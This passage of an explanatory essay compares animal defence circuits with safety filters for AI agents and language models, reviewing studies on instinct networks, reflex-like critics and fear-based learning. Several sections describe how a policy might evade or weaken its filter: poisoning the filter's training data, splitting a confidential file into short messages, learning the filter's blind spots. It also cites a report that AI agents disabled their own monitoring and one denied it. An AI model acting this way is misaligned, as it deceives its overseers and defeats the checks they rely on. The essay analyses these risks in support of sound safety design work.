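Defining a safe set also requires knowing every situation that could follow an action. For a language model, that would include everything a user might write next or do in the world. A language model has no clear counterpart to a car standing still. Refusing a request prevents harm from answering it, but does not undo earlier answers or determine what the user does afterwards.

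The number of possible texts makes the problem worse. A model that chooses each word or word fragment from a list of 100,000 can produce 10⁵⁰⁰ different answers of 100 fragments. Neural networks can approximate safe sets for complicated robots, so size alone does not make the problem unsolvable. But those networks learn from a simulator that shows when the robot has crashed, and no simulator can reliably show which answers would eventually help someone make a weapon.

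A classifier estimates how dangerous an exchange looks and compares the result with a threshold. Developers can add a safety margin by lowering the threshold, so that the classifier also blocks requests that are probably harmless. Engineers can calculate how much extra distance a car needs on a wet road, but developers have to choose the classifier's margin by testing it on examples, and its error rate on new requests may be different.

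## What do defensive circuits suggest for safety filters?

Several research groups have given artificial agents a protective module based on instinct, reflex or fear, and compared them with agents without one. Most of these modules had to learn what to avoid, so the experiments are better evidence about how animals arrange their defences than about whether a defence needs to be innate.

### Instinct networks

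Grbic and Risi (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts*, gave a simulated agent two neural networks. The policy network learned during the agent's lifetime. The instinct network evolved over many generations and stayed fixed while the agent learned. For each direction of movement, the instinct network produces its own action, a_I, and a number s between 0 and 1 that sets how much control the policy keeps:

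final action = s × a_P + (1 − s) × a_I

Suppose the policy outputs a move (a_P) of 0.1 units towards a hazard. If the instinct network sets s to 0.2 and outputs a move of 0.05 units in the opposite direction, the agent moves 0.02 units away from the hazard.

The agent started in the middle of a square with four hazardous areas. It had to find one of four goals that it could not see, guided only by reward. The table shows averages over 20 repetitions. Distance scores closer to zero are better.

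| Agent | Hazard violations | Distance score |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved policy with evolved instinct | 0.05 | −3.9 |
| Policy that evolved without an instinct | 0.03 | −11.3 |
| Random starting policy, no instinct | 75.9 | −13.3 |
| Evolved policy after removal of its instinct | 8.6 | −8.2 |
| Random starting policy with evolved instinct | 33.4 | −13.7 |

The instinct network mattered less than the drop from 75.9 violations to 0.05 suggests, because agents that evolved without one were just as safe. Evolution must therefore have made their policies cautious. Their main weakness was that they couldn't reach the goals. The instinct network also protected a policy poorly if the two had not evolved together, since a random policy with the network still entered the hazards 33 times.

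The table doesn't include violations during evolution. Each generation had 480 agents, and each agent took 2,000 steps for each of the four goals, or about 3.8 million steps per generation.

In *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, Grbic and Risi (2021) replaced evolution with ordinary reinforcement learning. They trained a simulated robot to reach a goal in an empty arena, froze its policy and added 24 hazards. An instinct network then learned to keep the robot out of the hazards, at a stage where collisions did not matter. Finally, they froze the instinct network and paired it with an untrained policy that had to learn a new task.

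In one task, the robot had to press the correct one of four buttons. Across ten training runs, the protected robot had a median of 608 collisions, or roughly one per 100 episodes. Policies that learned from scratch or had practised on the earlier task with hazards collided far more often. The protected robot moved more carefully and earned slightly less reward. When the task was to push a box to a goal, it earned about as much as the others, again with far fewer collisions.

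An instinct network that cared only about collisions might block everything, so the researchers also rewarded it for leaving the policy alone. Its reward at each step was

(1 − 100h) × m × r × 15

Here h is 1 during a collision and 0 otherwise, m is the share of control left to the policy, and r is the robot's progress towards the goal. As written, the formula also rewards a collision that happens while the robot is moving away from its goal, because the bracketed term and r are then both negative. The network learned to avoid hazards anyway, probably because the frozen policy nearly always headed for the goal.

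### A robot with a reflex

*Bresa* (Zhang, Solak and Ajoudani, 2025) describes a system inspired by spinal reflexes, which act without waiting for the brain. A task policy chooses a movement, and a controller carries it out in many small steps. Before each step, a neural network called the safety critic estimates the risk. If the risk exceeds a threshold, the system abandons the movement and a separate recovery policy takes over. The baseline had the same parts but checked the risk only once, before the whole movement.

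The researchers compared the two on a navigation task and a maze task. In the navigation task, random noise pushed a moving point off course among six obstacles. In the maze task, a simulated robot arm felt its way along a channel and was not allowed to press harder than 30 newtons. The figures are averages over 12 training runs.

| Task | Successes: Bresa | Successes: baseline | Violations: Bresa | Violations: baseline |
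|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation (120 episodes) | 61.75 | 12.50 | 1.08 | 2.08 |
| Maze (500 episodes) | 81.6 | 10.5 | 165.6 | 271.1 |

Frequent checks help because a movement that looks safe at the start can become dangerous. But learning was still unsafe with them, as about a third of the maze episodes ended in a violation. The gain in successes is less certain than the drop in violations, because the two methods succeeded about equally often when Zhang and colleagues varied the discount factors in the navigation task.

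After training, the best maze policy succeeded in 196 of 200 simulated runs and exceeded the force limit in two runs. With further training, it completed all ten runs on a real robot arm, some with extra obstacles or a person pushing the arm with a stick. Ten successes are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%.

This reflex was fast but not innate. Before the navigation task, the critic learned from 100,000 recorded movements, 5,000 of which ended in a violation, and it kept learning during the task. Its discount factor in that task was 0.65, which corresponds to a planning horizon of about 3 steps, while the task policy's was 0.95, which corresponds to about 20.

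### Learning about punishment separately

Most reinforcement learning treats punishment as negative reward, so a large gain can cancel out an earlier injury. *Parallel Reward and Punishment Control in Humans and Robots* (2017) introduced *MaxPain*, an algorithm that instead learns best-case predictions of reward and worst-case predictions of punishment in parallel, then combines them to choose an action. This made early exploration safer in two standard simulated tasks.

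In *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025) gave a simulated agent a Pavlovian fear system alongside its instrumental system. The fear system learns how much punishment to expect in each place and biases the agent towards withdrawal. A weight ω sets the strength of this bias, as in the model of the pigeons that lost food by pecking.

The agent had to cross a grid with painful squares to reach a goal. Over 1,000 episodes, raising ω to 0.5 reduced the total pain but increased the number of steps. At 0.9 the agent did badly on both measures, because it avoided pain so strongly that it had trouble finding the goal.

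A second maze offered a reward of 0.1 on one side and 1 on the other, but the path to the larger reward crossed a painful patch with a penalty of at least 0.5. The purely instrumental agent went to each side about equally often. As the fear weight rose, the agent learned less about the path to the larger reward. A guardrail of this kind limits losses partly by making the agent give up gains larger than the losses it avoids.

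The researchers also tried a weight that depends on how surprising recent outcomes have been. If δ is the latest prediction error, the agent keeps a running average of its size, Ω, and scales it to get the weight:

Ω(new) = (1 − α) × Ω(old) + α × |δ|

ω = κ × Ω, up to a maximum of 1

With α = 0.6 and κ = 6.5, the agent was almost as safe as with a fixed weight of 0.5 and needed fewer steps.

Mahajan and colleagues looked for the same flexibility in people. In virtual reality, 28 volunteers chose between touching a jellyfish and pulling their hand back, and a wrong choice usually brought a painful shock. A model with a flexible fear weight fitted their choices and reaction times better than one with a fixed weight. This is fairly weak evidence, because the direct measures of withdrawal bias showed no significant effect. Uncertainty also always fell during the session, so any model whose bias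 faded with practice would probably have fitted too. The researchers accept that a single system more sensitive to punishment might produce similar behaviour.

Complete separation may not be best either. Wang and Uchibe (2026), in *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, let the reward-seeking and punishment-avoiding parts of a MaxPain-style learner influence each other during training. In simulated mazes, a wheeled robot with this coupling had steadier collision rates than one whose two parts learned independently, though it learned slightly more slowly at first. Wang and Uchibe tuned their own method on these mazes but took the older methods' settings from previous work, which may have favoured the new method.

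*Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation* (Shan, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) reports faster learning and safer exploration in simulated agents whose Pavlovian module responds to radio signals. That module, too, learns what its cues predict.

| System | Where the protective behaviour came from | Did it change while the task policy learned? |
|---|---|---|
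| Instinct network (2020) | Simulated evolution | No |
| Instinct network (2021) | Reinforcement learning on one practice task | No |
| Bresa | Recorded violations, then further experience | Yes |
| Pavlovian fear system | Pre-trained withdrawal actions and learned predictions of pain | The predictions did, the actions did not |

Only the 2020 network acquired its behaviour through a process like natural selection. These experiments and the animal evidence suggest four rules for designing a safety filter. The rules cover its detector, its fallback action, its threshold and who can change the filter.

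### Keep the detector simple and separate

A mouse can flee from a looming disc even when its visual cortex is silenced. A safety filter with its own detector would likewise keep working if the policy learned something wrong. A simple detector is also easier to test. For example, researchers can use a short formula to predict when the locust's collision detector will fire most strongly.

Simple detectors make more mistakes, though. Bresa's critic had to distinguish the contact a robot needs to feel its way through a maze from contact that would break the force limit. A plain limit on force would react only once the arm was already pressing hard. The critic combines position, speed and force to predict when the limit will be broken, which makes it harder to check than a plain limit.

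A filter separate from the model also requires extra computation. A detector that reuses the model's calculations, like the first stage of Anthropic's newer classifier system, needs less. But it depends on the model's internal workings, so developers would presumably have to retest it whenever they retrain the model. Adding a second, independent check reduces the risk that one change disables both checks.

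### Keep a fallback ready

A mouse that has explored an arena has an escape ready before any threat appears, much like a backup controller with a fallback it has already checked.

A stored fallback can be out of date, as when mice in Vale and colleagues' study ran to where a shelter used to be. A filter therefore needs to check that its fallback still works, not just that one exists. A second fallback is useful too, as with mice that froze after finding their shelter closed.

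Braking is usually a safe response for a car, but a software agent can cause harm by stopping. An agent that halts halfway through moving customer records from one database to another may leave some records in neither. Before the agent starts, its designers would need to build in a fallback that finishes or reverses the transfer.

### Let context move the threshold, within limits

A fixed threshold can mean giving up rewards unnecessarily. *Costly avoidance of Pavlovian fear stimuli* describes an experiment in which people gave up rewards to avoid a cue they had learned to fear. Their avoidance weakened during the task but was still strong after 324 trials in which the feared outcome never came. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025), artificial agents with a lower fear threshold behaved in a way that the researchers compare to generalised anxiety disorder.

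The flexible fear weight partly avoids this problem, but it can fall very quickly. Suppose recent surprises average 0.1, which gives a weight of 0.65. After three steps without any surprise, the weight falls to 0.04. Because the formula measures surprise rather than safety, the weight falls just as fast when the agent correctly predicts a painful outcome. The instrumental system should have learned to avoid the pain by then, but a filter is meant for cases where the policy has not.

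Sugar water led mice to ignore most faint discs but hardly any dark ones, which suggests a compromise for safety filters. A filter could similarly use context to decide doubtful cases but always intervene above a fixed limit. Mice may have no such limit if the reward is large enough.

The information about context also has to be reliable. A car's filter can use a wheel sensor to detect a wet road, and the car's policy cannot falsify the reading. A language model's filter may have no evidence that a user makes vaccines except the user's own claim.

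### Control who can change the filter

Cortical areas that learn from experience can act through the vLGN to weaken a mouse's innate defence. This helps the mouse ignore false alarms, but can also lead it to drop a defence on weak evidence.

Lenzi and colleagues' mice stopped fleeing after 24 harmless discs. In the smoke detector example, fleeing was worthwhile if more than one alarm in 200 was real. At that rate, a mouse would see 24 harmless discs in a row 89% of the time. It would take about 600 harmless discs to be 95% confident that the true rate was lower. A filter that learned as readily as these mice could stop protecting against rare disasters simply because they seldom happen during training.

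An artificial policy creates a further problem because its objective may differ from its filter's. A mouse that wrongly suppresses its escape response may die, but a policy rewarded only for finishing its task gains from a weaker filter whether the alarms are true or false. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, agents weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and one later denied it.

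Blocking the policy's access to the filter's settings is not enough to protect a filter that keeps learning. Bresa's critic learns partly from movements that the task policy chose, so the policy influences the critic's training data. A capable policy could exploit this by producing many harmless cases that resemble a dangerous one, until the filter stopped reacting to them.

The vLGN experiments suggest a partial solution. Mice needed their higher visual areas to learn that the disc was harmless, but not to keep ignoring it afterwards. Developers could similarly separate a filter's training from its operation by changing it only during reviewed updates, using data that the policy did not select, and keeping it fixed in between. Anthropic did something like a reviewed update when its staff rewrote the rules of its biology classifier and retrained it.

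### Where the comparison fails

By simple geometry, a hawk on a collision course always produces a growing image. Fraud has no such signature, because a fraudulent invoice can look exactly like an honest one and differ only in facts that the document does not contain. Grbic and Risi's transferable instinct worked partly because they assumed that hazards looked the same to the robot's sensors in every task.

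Natural selection also needed an enormous number of deaths to set animals' thresholds. Developers can use simulated failures instead if the simulator is accurate, as with a robot driving between pillars. For harms that nobody can simulate well, they would have to learn from real cases. Natural selection also had time to work because hawks change slowly, whereas a filter that suits one AI model may be out of date when the next model arrives a few months later.

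The most important difference is that a safety filter guards against actions proposed by the policy itself, while a mouse's escape circuit protects it from an external threat, such as a predator. If the policy predicts a reward from a forbidden outcome, it may search for a route that the detector does not cover. For example, an agent that cannot send a confidential file might copy the contents into several short messages instead.

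A filter with a correctly calculated safe set would close these routes because it checks where actions lead, not what they look like. The looming detector has no such set and, like a classifier that screens text, responds to a cue that has usually meant danger. Animal defences are therefore a better guide to building fast, low-compute detectors for known dangers than to containing a policy that searches for gaps.

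### Signals that train and circuits that override

A defensive circuit can trigger an immediate action or drive learning that changes how the animal acts later. AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes attributes both functions to the same part of the brain in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*.

Byrnes assigns more than 90% of the human brain to a Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, amygdala and cerebellum. The Learning Subsystem's output is useless at first and improves with experience. The rest is the Steering Subsystem, basically the hypothalamus and brainstem, which evolved with ready-made responses. Its main function is to send rewards and other training signals to the Learning Subsystem. A squirrel's brainstem, for example, might reward the cortex for burying nuts. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* links this to an older proposal that evolution built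 many specific cost functions, which train different parts of the cortex.

The Steering Subsystem can also act on its own. Byrnes gives the example of a mouse fleeing from a bird, and argues that direct control makes sense when a single mistake is fatal. He explains that the mouse needs a detector outside the cortex because, although the visual cortex may learn to recognise expanding dark shapes, the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will do so and therefore cannot connect them to the escape circuit. The superior colliculus avoids this problem because its detector does not have to be learned from scratch.

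By the same argument, an override is limited in what it can cover. The Steering Subsystem has no direct access to learned concepts such as debt or popularity, so it can respond to them only if some simpler signal stands in for them. An animal's hardwired defences can therefore react to a looming shape, but a person has to learn an aversion to fraud, with innate signals guiding the learning.

The division is less clear in real circuits. Early visual experience and later learning both change how readily a mouse flees from a looming disc, so a ready-made defence is not necessarily fixed. This is consistent with Byrnes's distinction, which concerns how a circuit starts out and not whether it can change.

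One signal can also both trigger an immediate defence and cause the animal to learn to avoid the danger later. Seymour (2019) argues in *Pain* that pain exists to direct behaviour away from harm in both the short and the long term. When Kunwar and colleagues stimulated the ventromedial hypothalamus in mice, the animals immediately froze or ran, and they later avoided the place where they had been stimulated.

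The two jobs lead engineers to different designs. A penalty during training changes what the policy tends to do, and the effect can last after the penalty is removed. A filter changes only the current action, so the policy may still tend toward unsafe actions if the filter fails.

### Safety in the policy, in the filter or in both

Some researchers would rely mainly on the policy's own values for safety. A policy whose values include avoiding a harm can use everything it has learned to recognise that harm, including concepts that no simple detector could represent. It also has no incentive to look for gaps in a filter. *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* accordingly treats reward function design as critical for aligning AI systems that learn the way brains do.

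*Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) takes this approach with cars, arguing that fear should gently steer learning rather than rigidly constrain it at every moment. The learner tries to keep its average fear within a tolerable range, and the penalty is large enough that any drive with a safety violation scores worse than a safe one.

The further off a violation is, the larger the penalty needed to deter it. Suppose a policy can earn up to 1 unit of reward per step, discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.95, and might earn nothing if it stays safe. If a violation ends the episode after 10 steps, a penalty of about 13 units outweighs all the reward the policy could earn before it. If the violation comes after 50 steps, the penalty has to be about 240 units. Grbic and Risi note that too small a penalty permits unsafe behaviour, while too large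 a penalty can stop an agent from learning anything.

*ROSARL* (2023) lets the agent estimate a suitable penalty as it learns. In one of its tests, the agent applies the current estimate whenever it steps into lava, so it must make fatal mistakes to learn from them. This is acceptable in a simulation. The fear-based reward in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* needs only a few examples of a fatal state, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

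Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, objects that a robot has to know some prohibitions before it starts. A kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness could destroy everything that makes a mess, including children. He argues that designers have to impose such limits from outside, and that a more capable robot needs more of them. His opinion piece reports no experiments, and careful reward design could rule out his example. But Byrnes, who favours work on reward functions, says nobody knows how to give an AI a drive to do whatever its supervisor wants.

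Neither approach is reliable alone, so there is a good case for using both. Suppose a policy proposes a dangerous action once in 100 tasks, and a filter misses 1% of dangerous actions. If the two kinds of failure are independent, a dangerous action gets through once in 10,000 tasks. But if the policy has learned to propose only the dangerous actions that the filter misses, one gets through every 100 tasks, because the filter blocks none of them. The filter is therefore most useful with a policy that has not learned to evade it.

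Grbic and Risi's 2020 experiment gives some support for combining a cautious policy with a filter. The evolved policy and its instinct were far safer together than either was alone. The two networks had evolved together, so this does not show that any cautious policy would work as well with any filter. Wu and colleagues' four-legged robots also played much better when they had trained with their filter than when they received it after training.

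Developers could also penalise the policy each time the filter intervenes, so that the same signal overrides the policy's action and trains the policy. The penalty should teach the policy caution if the filter covers every route to the forbidden outcome, but could teach it to use any gaps in the filter.
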